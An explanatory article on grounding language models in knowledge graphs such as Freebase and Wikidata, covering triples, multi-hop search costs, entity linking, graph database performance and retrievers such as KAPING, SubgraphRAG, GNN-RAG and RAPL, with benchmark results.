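# Grounding language models in knowledge graphs: how facts are retrieved, what the search costs, and whether it reduces errors

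## What is a knowledge graph, and how does a language model use one?

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts that each link one thing to another, such as that the singer Fergie belonged to the band Black Eyed Peas, or that she acted in the film *Poseidon*. Search engines and voice assistants have used these graphs for years, and the name became common after Google introduced its Knowledge Graph in 2012. Researchers now also connect them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text by predicting one word after another. These models sometimes give false answers as fluently as true ones. Researchers hope a model will make fewer mistakes if it receives the relevant facts along with the question, a practice called grounding. Finding those facts is difficult because the largest public graphs contain billions of facts, and a question may need only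 two of them.

### Triples

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple, written as subject, relation, object. In (Poseidon, cast member, Fergie), the subject is a film and the object is a person in its cast. Both are entities, the things a graph has facts about, such as people, places and films. The relation, "cast member", is the named link between them. It has a direction, so swapping the subject and object would make the triple false.

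*Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines a knowledge graph as a subset of *E* × *R* × *E*, where *E* is a finite set of entities and *R* is a finite set of relations. That product contains every possible triple, including nonsensical ones such as (Fergie, cast member, Black Eyed Peas). The graph contains only the triples that a person or an import program has entered. A missing triple therefore proves little, because the fact may be false or may not have been entered yet.

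In real graphs, the object of a triple is often a date, a number or a piece of text, as in (Poseidon, publication date, 2006). Real graphs also store codes in place of names such as "Poseidon" and "publication date". *Efficient SPARQL Autocompletion via SPARQL* (2021) gives the example of Meryl Streep, who is Q873 in the graph Wikidata and m.05dfkg3 in the graph Freebase. Codes distinguish things that share a name. For example, Wikidata has one entry called "Elvis Presley" for the singer and another for an album.

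Triples are connected when they share an entity, which makes the collection a graph. A hop is one step along a triple from one entity to the next. Starting at Black Eyed Peas, one hop along "has part" leads to Fergie, and a second hop, backwards along "cast member", leads to Poseidon. A subgraph is any part of the graph, usually the triples that a person or program has selected as relevant to a question.

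### Freebase and Wikidata

Freebase began in 2007 at Metaweb, a company Google acquired in 2010. Google announced in 2014 that it would close the project, and the site stopped accepting edits on 31 March 2015 (Pellissier Tanon, Vrandečić and colleagues, 2016, *From Freebase to Wikidata*). Google's *Data Dumps* page still offers the last copy as a 22-gigabyte compressed file, with a notice that the data are outdated and that Google no longer maintains them. Most published tests still use Freebase, although it has no facts from after the spring of 2015.

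The reason is that the two sets of test questions most current methods use, according to Zhou and colleagues, both take their answers from Freebase. WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP), from 2016, has 1,639 test questions in everyday English. Complex WebQuestions (CWQ), from 2018, has harder questions that take more facts to answer. Such a set can be moved to a live graph, but some questions are lost. In *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, Baek, Aji and Saffari (2023) used existing tables that match Freebase codes to Wikidata codes to convert WebQSP, and ended up with 1,466 questions.

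Google closed Freebase in favour of Wikidata, a graph that anyone can edit. Wikidata opened in October 2012 and is hosted by the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia. About 24,000 volunteers a month were editing it in October 2025, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025), and it had about 119 million entries at the time. A year later it had more than 123 million.

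Freebase stored statements as facts, while Wikidata stores them as claims, to which editors can attach a source. Contradictory claims may stand side by side, so a disputed border can appear as each country draws it. Editors can also add qualifiers, such as the date someone took office, and mark a claim as preferred or deprecated.

Published sizes for these graphs vary, in Freebase's case by a factor of more than twenty, mostly because people count different things. Freebase often stores a fact twice, for example as a person's place of birth and again in that place's list of people born there. It needs more than six triples to record that Barack Obama had been president since 20 January 2009, while Wikidata needs one statement. Many more triples hold labels, identifiers and descriptions. Pellissier Tanon and colleagues removed all of these, along with about 42 million triples that Google could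 not relicense, which reduced nearly three billion triples to 442 million "useful" facts.

Wikidata's size depends on which download is counted. Patel-Schneider explains in *Benchmarking SPARQL Engines on Wikidata Queries*, a workshop paper from November 2025, that the "truthy" version has only plain triples. It omits qualifiers and deprecated claims, and includes ordinary claims only where editors have marked no preferred one. The full version adds a second, more elaborate encoding of every statement with its rank and qualifiers. The truthy count below comes from a database vendor, in OpenLink Software's *Announcing Wikidata Truthy Release 2025-11* (2025). Another count, from the trade publication BigDATAwire (2025), is lower than the full count from nine months earlier, although the graph had grown in the meantime, so it probably leaves out part of the full encoding.

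| Graph | Triples | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase, March 2015 | 2,997 million | everything in the last download | Pellissier Tanon and colleagues |
| Freebase, March 2015 | 442 million | "useful" facts only | Pellissier Tanon and colleagues |
| Freebase | 1.9 billion | a copy loaded to test query software | *Efficient SPARQL Autocompletion via SPARQL* |
| Freebase | 126 million | a much reduced version, to judge by the size | Zhou and colleagues |
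| Wikidata, January 2020 | 11.3 billion | the complete download | *Efficient SPARQL Autocompletion via SPARQL* |
| Wikidata, October 2024 | about 20 billion | the full version | Patel-Schneider |
| Wikidata, July 2025 | about 16 billion | triples in the Wikidata database | BigDATAwire |
| Wikidata, November 2025 | 8.1 billion | the truthy version | OpenLink Software |

By any of these counts, the graph is far too large to hand to a language model whole.

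### What a model has without the graph

A language model can answer many factual questions unaided. Its knowledge is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. No single parameter records Fergie's film roles, for example, so nobody can look them up in the parameters or correct them as easily as a database entry.

Baek and colleagues point out that the knowledge in a model's parameters can be incomplete, wrong or out of date. Retraining the model to update it is expensive, especially for facts that change all the time, such as exchange rates. It is also unclear which knowledge a model has used for a given answer. In their example, they asked GPT-3, a model OpenAI introduced in 2020, "Which member of Black Eyed Peas appeared in Poseidon?" From memory, it answered "Tariq Ali", a writer who was never in the band. When the researchers supplied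 three triples with the question, the same model correctly answered "Fergie".

This is a single example, chosen to make a point, and GPT-3 is an old model. A current model may well answer the question correctly from its parameters alone. But even a better model's parameters cannot contain what happens after its training ends. Wikimedia Deutschland makes this argument for Wikidata, which volunteers update daily, though it is promoting its own project. Zhou and colleagues, writing in 2025, still list outdated knowledge among the limits of language models, along with thin coverage of specialist fields and hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers.

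### From question to answer in five steps

KAPING, developed by Baek and colleagues, is one of the simplest grounding methods. It needs no training because all its components are ready-made.

A program first picks out the names in the question, "Black Eyed Peas" and "Poseidon", and matches each to an entity in the graph, a task called entity linking. The search starts from these matched entities, which are called topic entities. Poseidon is also a Greek god, so the program could match the name to the wrong entity. That mistake is hard to repair later, because even a careful selection among facts about the god will not turn up Fergie.

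The program then collects candidates by fetching the triples attached to each topic entity. Most of them are useless for answering the question. The film alone has 60 triples in Wikidata, including ones for its genre and publication date.

Then the program has to select. Leaving every candidate in would make the prompt long and costly, and Baek and colleagues warn that irrelevant triples can also mislead the model into a wrong answer. KAPING converts the question and each candidate into lists of numbers called embeddings, which come out similar for texts with similar meanings, and keeps the *K* candidates closest to the question. The component that does this selecting is the retriever. Much of the research on grounding consists of attempts to build a better one. In the published example, the model receives these three triples:

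- (Poseidon, cast member, Fergie)
- (Black Eyed Peas, has part, Kim Hill)
- (Black Eyed Peas, has part, Fergie)

The fourth step is to write the selected triples as text, with names in place of codes, because a language model takes text as input. Other researchers have designed or trained converters that turn triples into sentences, but Baek and colleagues found that simply writing the subject, relation and object in brackets, as in the list above, works well. The prompt begins with a line that introduces the triples as possibly relevant facts, followed by the triples and then the question.

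Last, the model generates its answer. Without grounding, it produces an answer *y* with probability *P*(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the question and any instructions. With grounding, the probability becomes *P*(*y* | *k*, *x*), where *k* is the text of the selected triples. Grounding doesn't change the model's parameters, so a correction to the graph can take effect with the next question, as long as the system searches the live graph and not an old copy.

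No single triple in the list answers the question, so the model has to find the one name that occurs with both the band and the film. Kim Hill, for example, is listed as a band member but has no recorded part in the film. The formula does not guarantee that the model uses *k*. The added text shifts the probabilities, but a model that strongly favours another answer may still give that answer. Readers can at least check the answer against the triples, which they cannot do when the model answers from memory.

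### Neighbouring techniques

Several other techniques combine language models with graphs or documents, and their overlapping names can be confusing. *Position* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by when they introduce the facts. Some techniques train a model on graph facts. For example, K-BERT inserts triples into the sentences that the model processes, and ERNIE adds a separate component for entities. Facts learned in training are stored in the model's parameters, where they become outdated like the rest of its knowledge.

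Grounding supplies facts to the model when somebody asks a question, which makes it a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Ordinary RAG retrieves passages of text from sources such as Wikipedia or a company's files. Baek and colleagues prefer triples because they are shorter, so the prompt takes less computation to process, and because the model only has to choose the triple that contains the answer instead of finding the answer in long documents full of other names. However, triples cover less than text does, since much of what people write down never becomes a triple.

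The name GraphRAG usually refers to a different method. The system that introduced the name uses a language model to build a new graph from a set of documents and summarise groups of related entities, so that people can ask broad questions about the whole set. This takes a long time. Wang and colleagues cite 281 minutes for a million tokens (words or pieces of words) with GPT-4. Systems that use Freebase or Wikidata search a graph that already exists.

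### Three ways to select the facts

KAPING ranks every candidate triple by its similarity to the question and keeps the top few. This is quick and doesn't call the language model until it's time to generate the answer. Since October 2025, developers have been able to do something similar with Wikidata's embeddings, which Wikimedia Deutschland offers in a free public database that accepts searches in plain language. However, ranking scores each triple separately, so the triple about Kim Hill looks as good as the one about Fergie's place in the band.

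Other systems have the language model explore the graph step by step. Think-on-Graph, one of the three methods Zhou and colleagues tested, starts from the topic entity and has the model judge which relations and entities look promising. At each hop it keeps a fixed number of the best paths and discards (prunes) the rest, a procedure called beam search. Starting from Poseidon, the model might choose "cast member" over "genre", reach the actors, and then look for one linked to the band. These judgements require extra model calls before the model begins to answer.

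The model can also write a query for the database to run. In SPARQL, the standard query language for triples, a query can leave a blank in a triple, and the database returns whatever fills it. Here the query would request every *x* for which both (Black Eyed Peas, has part, *x*) and (Poseidon, cast member, *x*) are in the graph. The database would return Fergie without ranking candidates, as long as the model had used the right codes for both entities and both relations.

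## Why are the right facts hard to find in a large graph?

Wikidata holds 60 triples for the film *Poseidon*, which is a small number to search. Baek and colleagues found that 27% of the questions in WebQSP have more than 1,000 triples around the entities they name. A short fact with its brackets and commas takes roughly 15 tokens, so 1,000 triples take about 15,000, while the original GPT-3 could accept only about 2,000 at a time. These counts cover only the triples that directly touch an entity named in the question, and the answer is often further away in the graph.

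### How the search grows with each hop

Suppose every entity has 60 triples, and each triple leads to another entity with 60 triples. Then there are 60 one-hop paths from the topic entity, 60 × 60 two-hop paths, and 60 to the power of *h* paths of *h* hops.

| Hops | Paths | Tokens, at 15 per triple |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 900 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 54,000 |
| 3 | 216,000 | 3.24 million |

The token column counts only the last triple of each path, but including the earlier triples would add less than 2%. Some questions need a fourth hop, which brings the total to about 13 million paths. *BYOKG-RAG* (Mavromatis, Adeshina and colleagues, 2025) reports that WebQSP questions need one to two hops and CWQ questions need one to four.

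Real graphs do not grow this evenly. Many triples end in a date or a piece of text, from which no further hop is possible, and different paths often meet at the same entity, so the real numbers are smaller. But a few entities have a vast number of links, which pushes the numbers up, and these entities are hard to avoid. For example, Wikidata has the triple (Black Eyed Peas, instance of, musical group). One hop along it leads to "musical group", and a second hop, backwards along the same relation, leads to every other entity that Wikidata classes as a musical group.

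This unevenness comes from the direction of the links. Editors write a limited number of triples about a film or a band, so the number with that entity as subject stays manageable. But any number of triples can share an object, and a country, a profession or a genre can be the object of millions. A search program can't ignore these incoming links, because it often has to follow them backwards, as in the hop from Fergie to *Poseidon* along "cast member".

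Cui, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *KGFR*, give the example of China, which a "citizens" relation can connect to millions of people. Dropping China from the search would also remove the triples for its capital and official language, so the researchers limit each relation of an entity separately. If a relation leads to no more than a set number of neighbours, their program follows all of them. Otherwise, it keeps only the triples that connect to entities it has already reached. The program therefore keeps China's capital and any citizen whom the question also names, but it can miss the answer if that is a citizen whom it could have reached only through China.

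In *Foresight-over-Graph*, Hong, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted the links of the Freebase entities behind the CWQ and WebQSP test sets. They found more highly connected entities in CWQ, so each hop in a CWQ question tends to open more branches.

### How far to search

Stopping after one hop keeps the search small but misses many answers. Baek and colleagues measured this on the 4,000 English test questions in Mintaka, a set of complex questions written for Wikidata. One-hop facts could answer only 40% of the test questions, and adding two-hop facts raised the share to 62%.

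The wider search also makes useful facts a smaller share of the candidates. When Baek and colleagues drew ten triples at random from the one-hop candidates, at least one contained the answer for 11.5% of Mintaka questions. With two-hop candidates, this fell to 1.8%. Ranking the candidates by similarity to the question did much better than random selection. But although the second hop made 22 percentage points more questions answerable in principle, it raised the share with an answer in the top ten only from 25.4% to 26.7%. For the top 30, the share rose somewhat more, from 35.4% to 40.0%. Baek and colleagues used one-hop facts in their main experiments.

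Pruning after the first hop would keep the search small, but that hop often doesn't show which triples are promising. Hong and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Which song performed by singer A won award B?" The first hop from the singer leads to a list of songs that all fit the question equally well. Only the second hop shows which song won the award. A program that keeps only a handful of songs after the first hop has no basis for choosing them, and if it discards the right one, the later steps are unlikely to find the answer.

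### Starting from the wrong entity

All the figures so far depend on the search starting from the right entities. In most published tests it does, because the questions come with their topic entities already marked. Cui and colleagues, for example, treat the topic entities as part of the question. A person who types a question into a chatbot doesn't mark them, so a program has to do the entity linking.

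Baek and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing Mintaka's labels with the output of ReFinED, an entity-linking program from 2022. The share of questions that one-hop facts could answer fell from 40% to 22%, so nearly half of the answerable questions were lost before triple selection began.

The accuracy of the models' answers with KAPING also fell, though less sharply, by between 2.2 and 6.1 percentage points across six models. All six still did better than without any triples, but the gain from grounding shrank by between 37% and 76%. The 13-billion-parameter version of OPT, a family of models that Meta released in 2022, lost the largest share of its gain. It answered 26.8% of questions correctly without triples, 33.4% with triples around the labelled entities, and 28.4% with triples around the entities that ReFinED found. Linking programs may have improved since then, but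 any system that scores well with labelled entities will probably do worse on plain text.

A search can go wrong when a name has two meanings, like Poseidon, or when people use a different name for an entity than the graph does. Mavromatis and colleagues at Amazon give the example of a question about "Jamaican people", where the search should start from the entity "Jamaica". Their system looks for entities with similar spelling, which works here but would not connect "Dutch" to "Netherlands". It can also compare embeddings, which might make that connection. By default it keeps the three best matches for each name, so that one bad match does not ruin the search.

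This makes the search larger again. If every entity has 60 triples, as assumed above, starting from three entities instead of one increases the number of two-hop paths from 3,600 to 10,800, and most of the additional paths begin at the wrong entity.

### Different words for the same relation

Relations have a similar problem. The question about *Poseidon* asks which "member" of the band "appeared in" the film, but the relations in Wikidata are named "has part" and "cast member". A program that searched for the question's own words would miss "has part" and match only the word "member" in "cast member".

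Relation names also differ from graph to graph. Cui and colleagues note that the link between a country and its capital is /location/country/capital in Freebase and P36 in Wikidata. A retriever trained on Freebase's names may therefore work badly on Wikidata, even for questions about the same facts. To address this, they have a language model write a plain description of each relation, based on its name and a few example triples. For instance, sports.sport.teams becomes a sentence about how a sport is associated with the teams that take part in it. The retriever then compares the question with these descriptions instead of the original names. Each relation has to be described only once, and graphs have far fewer relations than entities.

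### What a graph database does quickly and slowly

A graph database stores triples and answers queries about them. It typically keeps several sorted copies of the triples, such as one sorted by subject and another by object. To find everything about *Poseidon*, the database jumps to the film's code in a sorted copy and reads the entries that follow. The size of the graph has little effect on how long this takes.

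Combining patterns is harder. To find the band member who appeared in *Poseidon*, the database can fetch the band's members and the film's cast, then check which names are in both lists. These lists are short, but with long lists, the order in which the software combines them can determine whether a query takes a second or several minutes, and the software has to choose the order before it knows all the results. Patterns without a fixed number of hops are harder still, such as a search for every place inside a country, through any number of districts and provinces.

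Patel-Schneider timed four database programs on an October 2024 copy of Wikidata, with a limit of ten minutes per query. One set of test queries consists of fragments of real queries that had timed out on Wikidata's public service in 2017 and 2018. The table gives the average times for Blazegraph, the software behind that service, and QLever, a newer program from the University of Freiburg.

| Type of query | Queries | Blazegraph | QLever |
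|---|---|---|---|
| One pattern | 280 | 3.1 s | 0.8 s |
| Several patterns combined | 681 | 9.7 s | 4.6 s |
| Patterns with optional parts | 498 | 20.9 s | 17.0 s |
| Paths, including open-ended ones | 660 | 25.3 s | 4.3 s |
| Other, often mixed, constructions | 539 | 96.1 s | 3.2 s |

These queries are unusually demanding, and each could return up to ten million answers. On 850 simpler queries with at most 1,000 answers each, Blazegraph took 0.6 seconds on average and QLever about a hundredth of a second. Some queries also failed, which the averages don't show. QLever, for example, failed on 127 of the queries with optional parts, and its most common problem overall was running out of memory.

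Fetching the triples around one ordinary entity rarely slows a grounding system down. Long lists of answers and open-ended searches are more likely to do so.

### The limits of Wikidata's public service

Developers who do not want to run their own copy of Wikidata can query its public service. For years, the service held the whole graph, which by 2025 was growing by about a billion triples a year, according to Wikidata's *SPARQL query service/WDQS graph split*. Blazegraph, the service's database software, could no longer handle the graph. Reloading the data took one to two months and sometimes crashed partway, and queries were timing out more often.

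On 9 May 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation split the service in two. One graph contains scholarly articles, which volunteers and programs had added in large numbers in the late 2010s, and the main graph contains everything else. The two were almost equal in size in a test load before the split, with 7.68 billion triples in the main graph and 7.64 billion in the scholarly one, according to a log on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public tracker for technical work. The main graph has probably grown since. The foundation switched off the last public service with the full graph on 20 January 2026, according to *Decommission WDQS full graph endpoint (wdqs2009)* on Phabricator.

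Most everyday questions need only the main graph. But finding out where a paper's author was born requires both graphs, because the paper is in one and the person is in the other. SPARQL can combine results from two services, but Patel-Schneider warns that such queries can take a lot of computation.

The service also cuts off queries after about 60 seconds, as a Wikimedia engineer confirmed in 2026 in Wikimedia Phabricator's *better information on recent benchmarking + some comments*. The limit is approximate because several layers of software each apply their own timeout, and some restart their timers while data are still arriving, as engineers explain in Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS*. One user on Wikimedia Phabricator requested everything in India along with the state it belongs to. The query had almost 200,000 results and timed out when the service also had to look up their names. A version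 limited to 1,000 results took about four seconds.

In Patel-Schneider's tests of 298 queries from the service's logs, Blazegraph completed half within about 0.5 seconds. With a 60-second limit, 16 timed out and another 21 failed for other reasons, so about one query in eight produced no answer. QLever timed out on six and failed on one. The test machine gave the programs more memory than public services usually do, so the public service may well do worse.

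Wikimedia's engineers have chosen QLever as the replacement. Wikidata's *Proposal*, from 2026, describes the current service as close to its technical limits, with about one serious incident a week. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, gives summer 2027 as the date for the move. In the engineers' tests, QLever could load about twice as many triples as the main graph now holds, roughly the size of the old, undivided graph. The main and scholarly graphs nevertheless remain separate in the work on the new service, according to Wikimedia Phabricator.

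### Do longer context windows remove the problem?

A model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once, measured in tokens. Some models now accept a million tokens or more. A million tokens can hold about 67,000 triples at 15 tokens each, which is far too little for a large graph. The 8.1 billion triples in the truthy version of Wikidata would need about 120 billion tokens, and even the 442 million "useful" facts in Freebase would need 6.6 billion.

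However, answering one question does not require the whole graph. In the uniform example, everything within two hops of a topic entity comes to about 54,000 tokens, which fits easily in the context window. Three hops do not fit, and neither does a two-hop search that reaches an entity like China. For many simple questions, the size of the window is therefore less of an obstacle than it was in 2023. A developer could skip the selection and give the model the entire neighbourhood, but the model would have to process a much longer prompt for every question, and any mistake in entity linking would remain.

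Giving a model more triples can make its answers worse. Baek and colleagues varied the number of triples in the prompt from 0 to 30 and found that most models did best with five or ten. The OPT models did much worse with 15 and 30, probably because irrelevant triples distracted them. Thirty triples take up only about 450 tokens, so performance dropped well before the prompt was full. But these were small models from 2022, so their results are weak evidence about current ones.

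Cui and colleagues wrote in 2025 that token and memory limits make it infeasible to feed a large graph directly to a model. They did not test the more realistic case of feeding it a single entity's neighbourhood. Such a test would compare a current model's answers when it gets every fact within two hops of the entity with its answers when it gets a short selection of those facts.

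## How well does ranking facts by similarity work?

KAPING (2023) ranks triples with a ready-made similarity measure. Later systems train a small neural network to score them instead, mainly because similarity works badly when the answer is more than one hop away.

### How KAPING scores a triple

The embeddings that KAPING compares come from an encoder, a small language model that turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector). Baek and colleagues used MPNet, an encoder trained on a billion pairs of sentences.

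A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top part multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The bottom part divides by their lengths, so only their directions matter. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

This invented example uses vectors of two numbers, though real ones contain hundreds. Suppose the encoder gives the question "Which member of Black Eyed Peas appeared in Poseidon?" the vector (4, 3), which has a length of 5. The three triples below also have vectors of length 5, so the bottom part of the fraction is always 25.

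| Triple | Vector | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Poseidon, cast member, Fergie) | (3, 4) | (12 + 12) / 25 | 0.96 |
| (Black Eyed Peas, has part, Fergie) | (5, 0) | (20 + 0) / 25 | 0.80 |
| (Poseidon, publication date, 2006) | (0, 5) | (0 + 15) / 25 | 0.60 |

A program that keeps two triples would drop the publication date. KAPING keeps ten and puts them before the question. It places the most similar ones last because earlier research found that models tend to repeat answers from the end of a prompt, but the order made little difference for most models. The choice of encoder also mattered little. One trained on web searches ranked the answer in the top ten about as often as MPNet did.

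### What KAPING gained

Baek and colleagues tested KAPING on eleven models from 2022 or earlier, ranging from 0.8 billion to 175 billion parameters. They used the WebQSP questions, with both Freebase and Wikidata as the graph, and the Mintaka questions with Wikidata. They counted a response as correct if it contained the name of a right answer, or an alternative name for it listed in the graph.

For comparison, the same models also answered without any triples, with ten triples drawn at random from around the topic entities, and with facts each model had generated beforehand. The table shows the average accuracy of the eleven models, in percent.

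| Facts in the prompt | WebQSP, Freebase | WebQSP, Wikidata | Mintaka, Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.55 | 32.85 | 26.16 |
| Written by the model itself | 22.67 | 26.42 | 22.41 |
| Ten random triples | 37.22 | 38.27 | 28.22 |
| Ten most similar triples (KAPING) | 47.94 | 50.69 | 32.27 |

Facts the models wrote themselves made the answers worse, so the improvement did not come just from having more text in the prompt. Random triples did help, accounting for nearly 8 of the 18 points KAPING gained on WebQSP with Freebase. Ten random triples contained the answer to a quarter of those questions, which helps explain the gain.

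The gains behind these averages differ widely between models. The 3-billion-parameter version of T0, a model trained to follow written instructions, rose from 21.4% to 52.3% on WebQSP with Freebase. The largest GPT-3 model rose from 63.59% to 73.89% on the same test, but gained only 2 points on WebQSP with Wikidata and rose only from 56.33% to 56.86% on Mintaka. Larger models can store more facts in their parameters, which leaves less for the graph to add. Current models store more facts than GPT-3 did, so the average gains are a poor guide to how much KAPING would help them.

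The prompt's wording also had a large effect. Without triples, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT answered 29.8% of the WebQSP questions with one phrasing and 18.7% with another. Baek and colleagues tried both phrasings for each model and reported the better result, which makes the comparison reasonably fair. But they ran each model only once, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

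KAPING's results depended heavily on whether the ten triples in the prompt contained the answer. They did for 60.6% of the WebQSP questions with Freebase and 64.4% with Wikidata, but for only 25.4% of the Mintaka questions. For the other three quarters of the Mintaka questions, the model had to answer from memory, and the triples could mislead it.

The same measurements help explain why most models did best with five or ten triples. On WebQSP with Freebase, the most similar triple contained the answer for 40.3% of questions, the top ten for 60.6%, and the top thirty for 64.5%. Going from ten triples to thirty therefore made the answer available for only about another 4% of questions, and for most questions it just added irrelevant facts.

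### Why similarity fails over several hops

A graph can answer the question "What currency does a visitor to the Colosseum need?" with the triples (Colosseum, country, Italy) and (Italy, currency, euro). The first triple mentions neither visitors nor money. A triple giving the Colosseum's annual visitor count looks much closer to the question, although it is useless here. The euro triple mentions currency but not the Colosseum, and the question doesn't mention Italy.

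Similarity ranking scores each triple only on its own text, not on what it connects to, so it can't detect that the two triples belong together, as a person can. This is also why adding two-hop facts barely increased the share of Mintaka questions with an answer in KAPING's top ten.

In *Simple Is Effective*, Li, Miao and Li (2024) tested similarity ranking with a newer encoder and selected 100 triples instead of ten. The selected triples contained 94% of the correct answers for WebQSP questions that need one hop, but only 25% for those that need two. A third of the WebQSP questions and most of the CWQ questions need at least two hops, so the newer encoder and larger selection were not enough.

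### SubgraphRAG: a small network trained to score triples

Li and colleagues' own system, SubgraphRAG, still gives every triple a separate score, but the score comes from a neural network trained on questions with known answers. The network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple type that passes its input through a few layers of learned weights. It calculates

*p* = MLP([*q*, *s*, *r*, *o*, *d*])

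where *q* is the vector for the question, *s*, *r* and *o* are the vectors for the triple's subject, relation and object, and *d* describes where the triple lies in relation to the topic entities. The output *p* is the estimated probability that the triple is useful. The program keeps the triples with the highest values, 100 by default, which is about 2.3% of the candidates.

Ranking facts by similarity stays fast because a computer can score all the triples at once. The vectors for entities and relations don't depend on the question, so the program calculates them in advance. A new triple that combines a known relation with known entities needs no new vectors.

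The position *d* is computed in rounds, starting with the value 1 for every topic entity and 0 for every other entity. In each round, an entity's new value is the average of the previous values of all entities with a triple pointing to it. In the Colosseum example, if four candidate triples point to Italy and one comes from the Colosseum, Italy has the value (1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25 after one round. If the only triple pointing to the euro comes from Italy, the euro gets 0.25 one round later.

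| Entity | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Italy | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Euro | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The column in which a number appears shows how many hops the entity is from the Colosseum. The program repeats the procedure with all links reversed to cover entities it can reach only by following links backwards. The subject's and object's values together make up *d*.

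To train the network, the researchers needed examples of useful triples, but the question sets contain only questions and answers. They therefore took the shortest paths in the graph between the topic entities and the correct answers, and treated the triples on these paths as useful and all others as useless. Training adjusts the network's weights to make this sum as large as possible:

Σ log *p* (triples on a shortest path) + Σ log(1 − *p*) (all other triples)

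The sum grows when the network gives high probabilities to triples on the paths and low probabilities to the rest.

Li and colleagues also trained a version without *d*, which shows how much the position information contributes. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers that appeared in the 100 selected triples.

| Questions | Similarity only | Trained, without position | SubgraphRAG |
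|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP, one hop | 94.3 | 93.3 | 97.7 |
| WebQSP, two hops | 25.3 | 87.4 | 88.1 |
| CWQ, one hop | 90.3 | 93.2 | 94.6 |
| CWQ, two hops | 47.2 | 87.0 | 91.6 |
| CWQ, three or more hops | 28.9 | 79.3 | 74.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from training. For instance, the network can learn that questions about currency often need a "country" triple, even though the two share no words. Position adds little to these figures and seems to hurt results on the longest questions, although those make up only 6% of CWQ questions.

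Position is more useful for finding the triples that lead to the answer, especially when a question names several entities, like the one about Black Eyed Peas and *Poseidon*. For such questions in CWQ, similarity ranking found 40% of the triples on the shortest paths, the trained network without position found 57%, and SubgraphRAG found 75%.

Better selection also led to better answers. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini triples from different retrievers, with the same prompt, and measured Hit, the share of questions for which its response contained at least one correct answer. On WebQSP, Hit was 71.0% without triples, 78.2% with similarity ranking and 90.1% with SubgraphRAG. On CWQ, the figures were 42.3%, 49.2% and 62.0%. Even with a much newer model than KAPING's, similarity ranking added about 7 points on each set, and the trained retriever added another 12 or 13.

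The best number of triples now depends more on the model. With 500 triples instead of 100, GPT-4o-mini's Hit on CWQ rose from 62.0% to 65.0%. Its F1 score, which also falls when an answer is wrong or missing, rose from 54.1 to 55.4, which suggests that the longer prompt did more than lead the model to list more answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, did clearly worse with more triples. KAPING worked best with five to ten triples, probably more because of the models available in 2022 than because of graphs.

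### GNN-RAG: passing scores along the links

SubgraphRAG accounts for a triple's position, but its network never combines the contents of neighbouring triples. A graph neural network (GNN) combines them by passing information between linked entities. *GNN-RAG* (Mavromatis and Karypis, 2025) uses a GNN to find likely answers, then gives the language model the paths that lead to them.

At the start, the topic entities have a weight of 1 and all other entities have a weight of 0. In each layer of the network, every entity gathers messages from its neighbours. The message along one link is

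*p* × ReLU(*q* ⊙ *r*)

where *p* is the neighbour's current weight, *q* is a vector for the question and *r* is a vector for the relation. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two vectors number by number, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. A message is therefore strong only if the neighbour already has a high weight and the relation fits the question. The network adds up each entity's messages, combines them with what the entity had before, and calculates new weights for the next layer.

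The network has six layers by default. After the third, the weights return to their starting values but the entities keep their accumulated information, so the second pass, through the last three layers, can start with some information about what lies further along each path. The network also uses three versions of *q*, each of which can emphasize a different part of the question. Training on questions and their answers raises the final weights of correct answers and lowers those of all other entities.

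The program then takes the most likely entities and finds the shortest paths to them from the topic entities. For the question "Which language do Jamaican people speak?", the candidates include English, Jamaican English and French. The path to French runs from Jamaica to nearby Haiti, then to Haiti's official language. The language model receives this path as text and can reject it because it doesn't answer the question.

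These paths are short, so the median CWQ prompt contains 114 tokens of graph facts, compared with 1,442 for SubgraphRAG. With a version of Llama 2 7B trained for the task, GNN-RAG reached a Hit of 85.7% on WebQSP and 66.8% on CWQ.

It is unclear whether GNN-RAG or SubgraphRAG is the better retriever, because each team's comparison favours its own. Mavromatis and Karypis, using ChatGPT as the answering model, report that GNN-RAG leads on CWQ by 64.1% to 56.2%. Li and colleagues, using GPT-4o-mini, report that SubgraphRAG leads by 62.0% to 59.6%. They also tried adding a graph neural network to SubgraphRAG and found that it often made the selection worse, possibly because mixing information from neighbours blurred the differences between triples.

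### RAPL: better examples to learn from

SubgraphRAG learns from shortest paths, and GNN-RAG gives them to the language model. But a shortest path can reach the right answer through a relation the question doesn't ask about. *Learning Efficient and Generalizable Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "What movie with film character named Woodson did Tupac star in?", to which the answer is *Gridlock'd*. One path in Freebase goes from Tupac to the film through his acting role, and an equally short one goes through a music recording. A retriever trained on the second path learns to look up recordings when someone asks about film roles.

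RAPL has GPT-4o check the examples before training. A program lists the paths from the topic entity to the answer, including some up to two hops longer than the shortest, and GPT-4o picks the ones that make sense for the question. This helps mainly on the harder questions. With GPT-4o-mini as the answering model, Hit on CWQ was 68.0% with the checked paths and 63.8% with shortest paths, while on WebQSP the two were almost equal. When GPT-4o-mini did the checking, there was almost no improvement over shortest paths, so the method needs a strong model, though only to prepare the training data.

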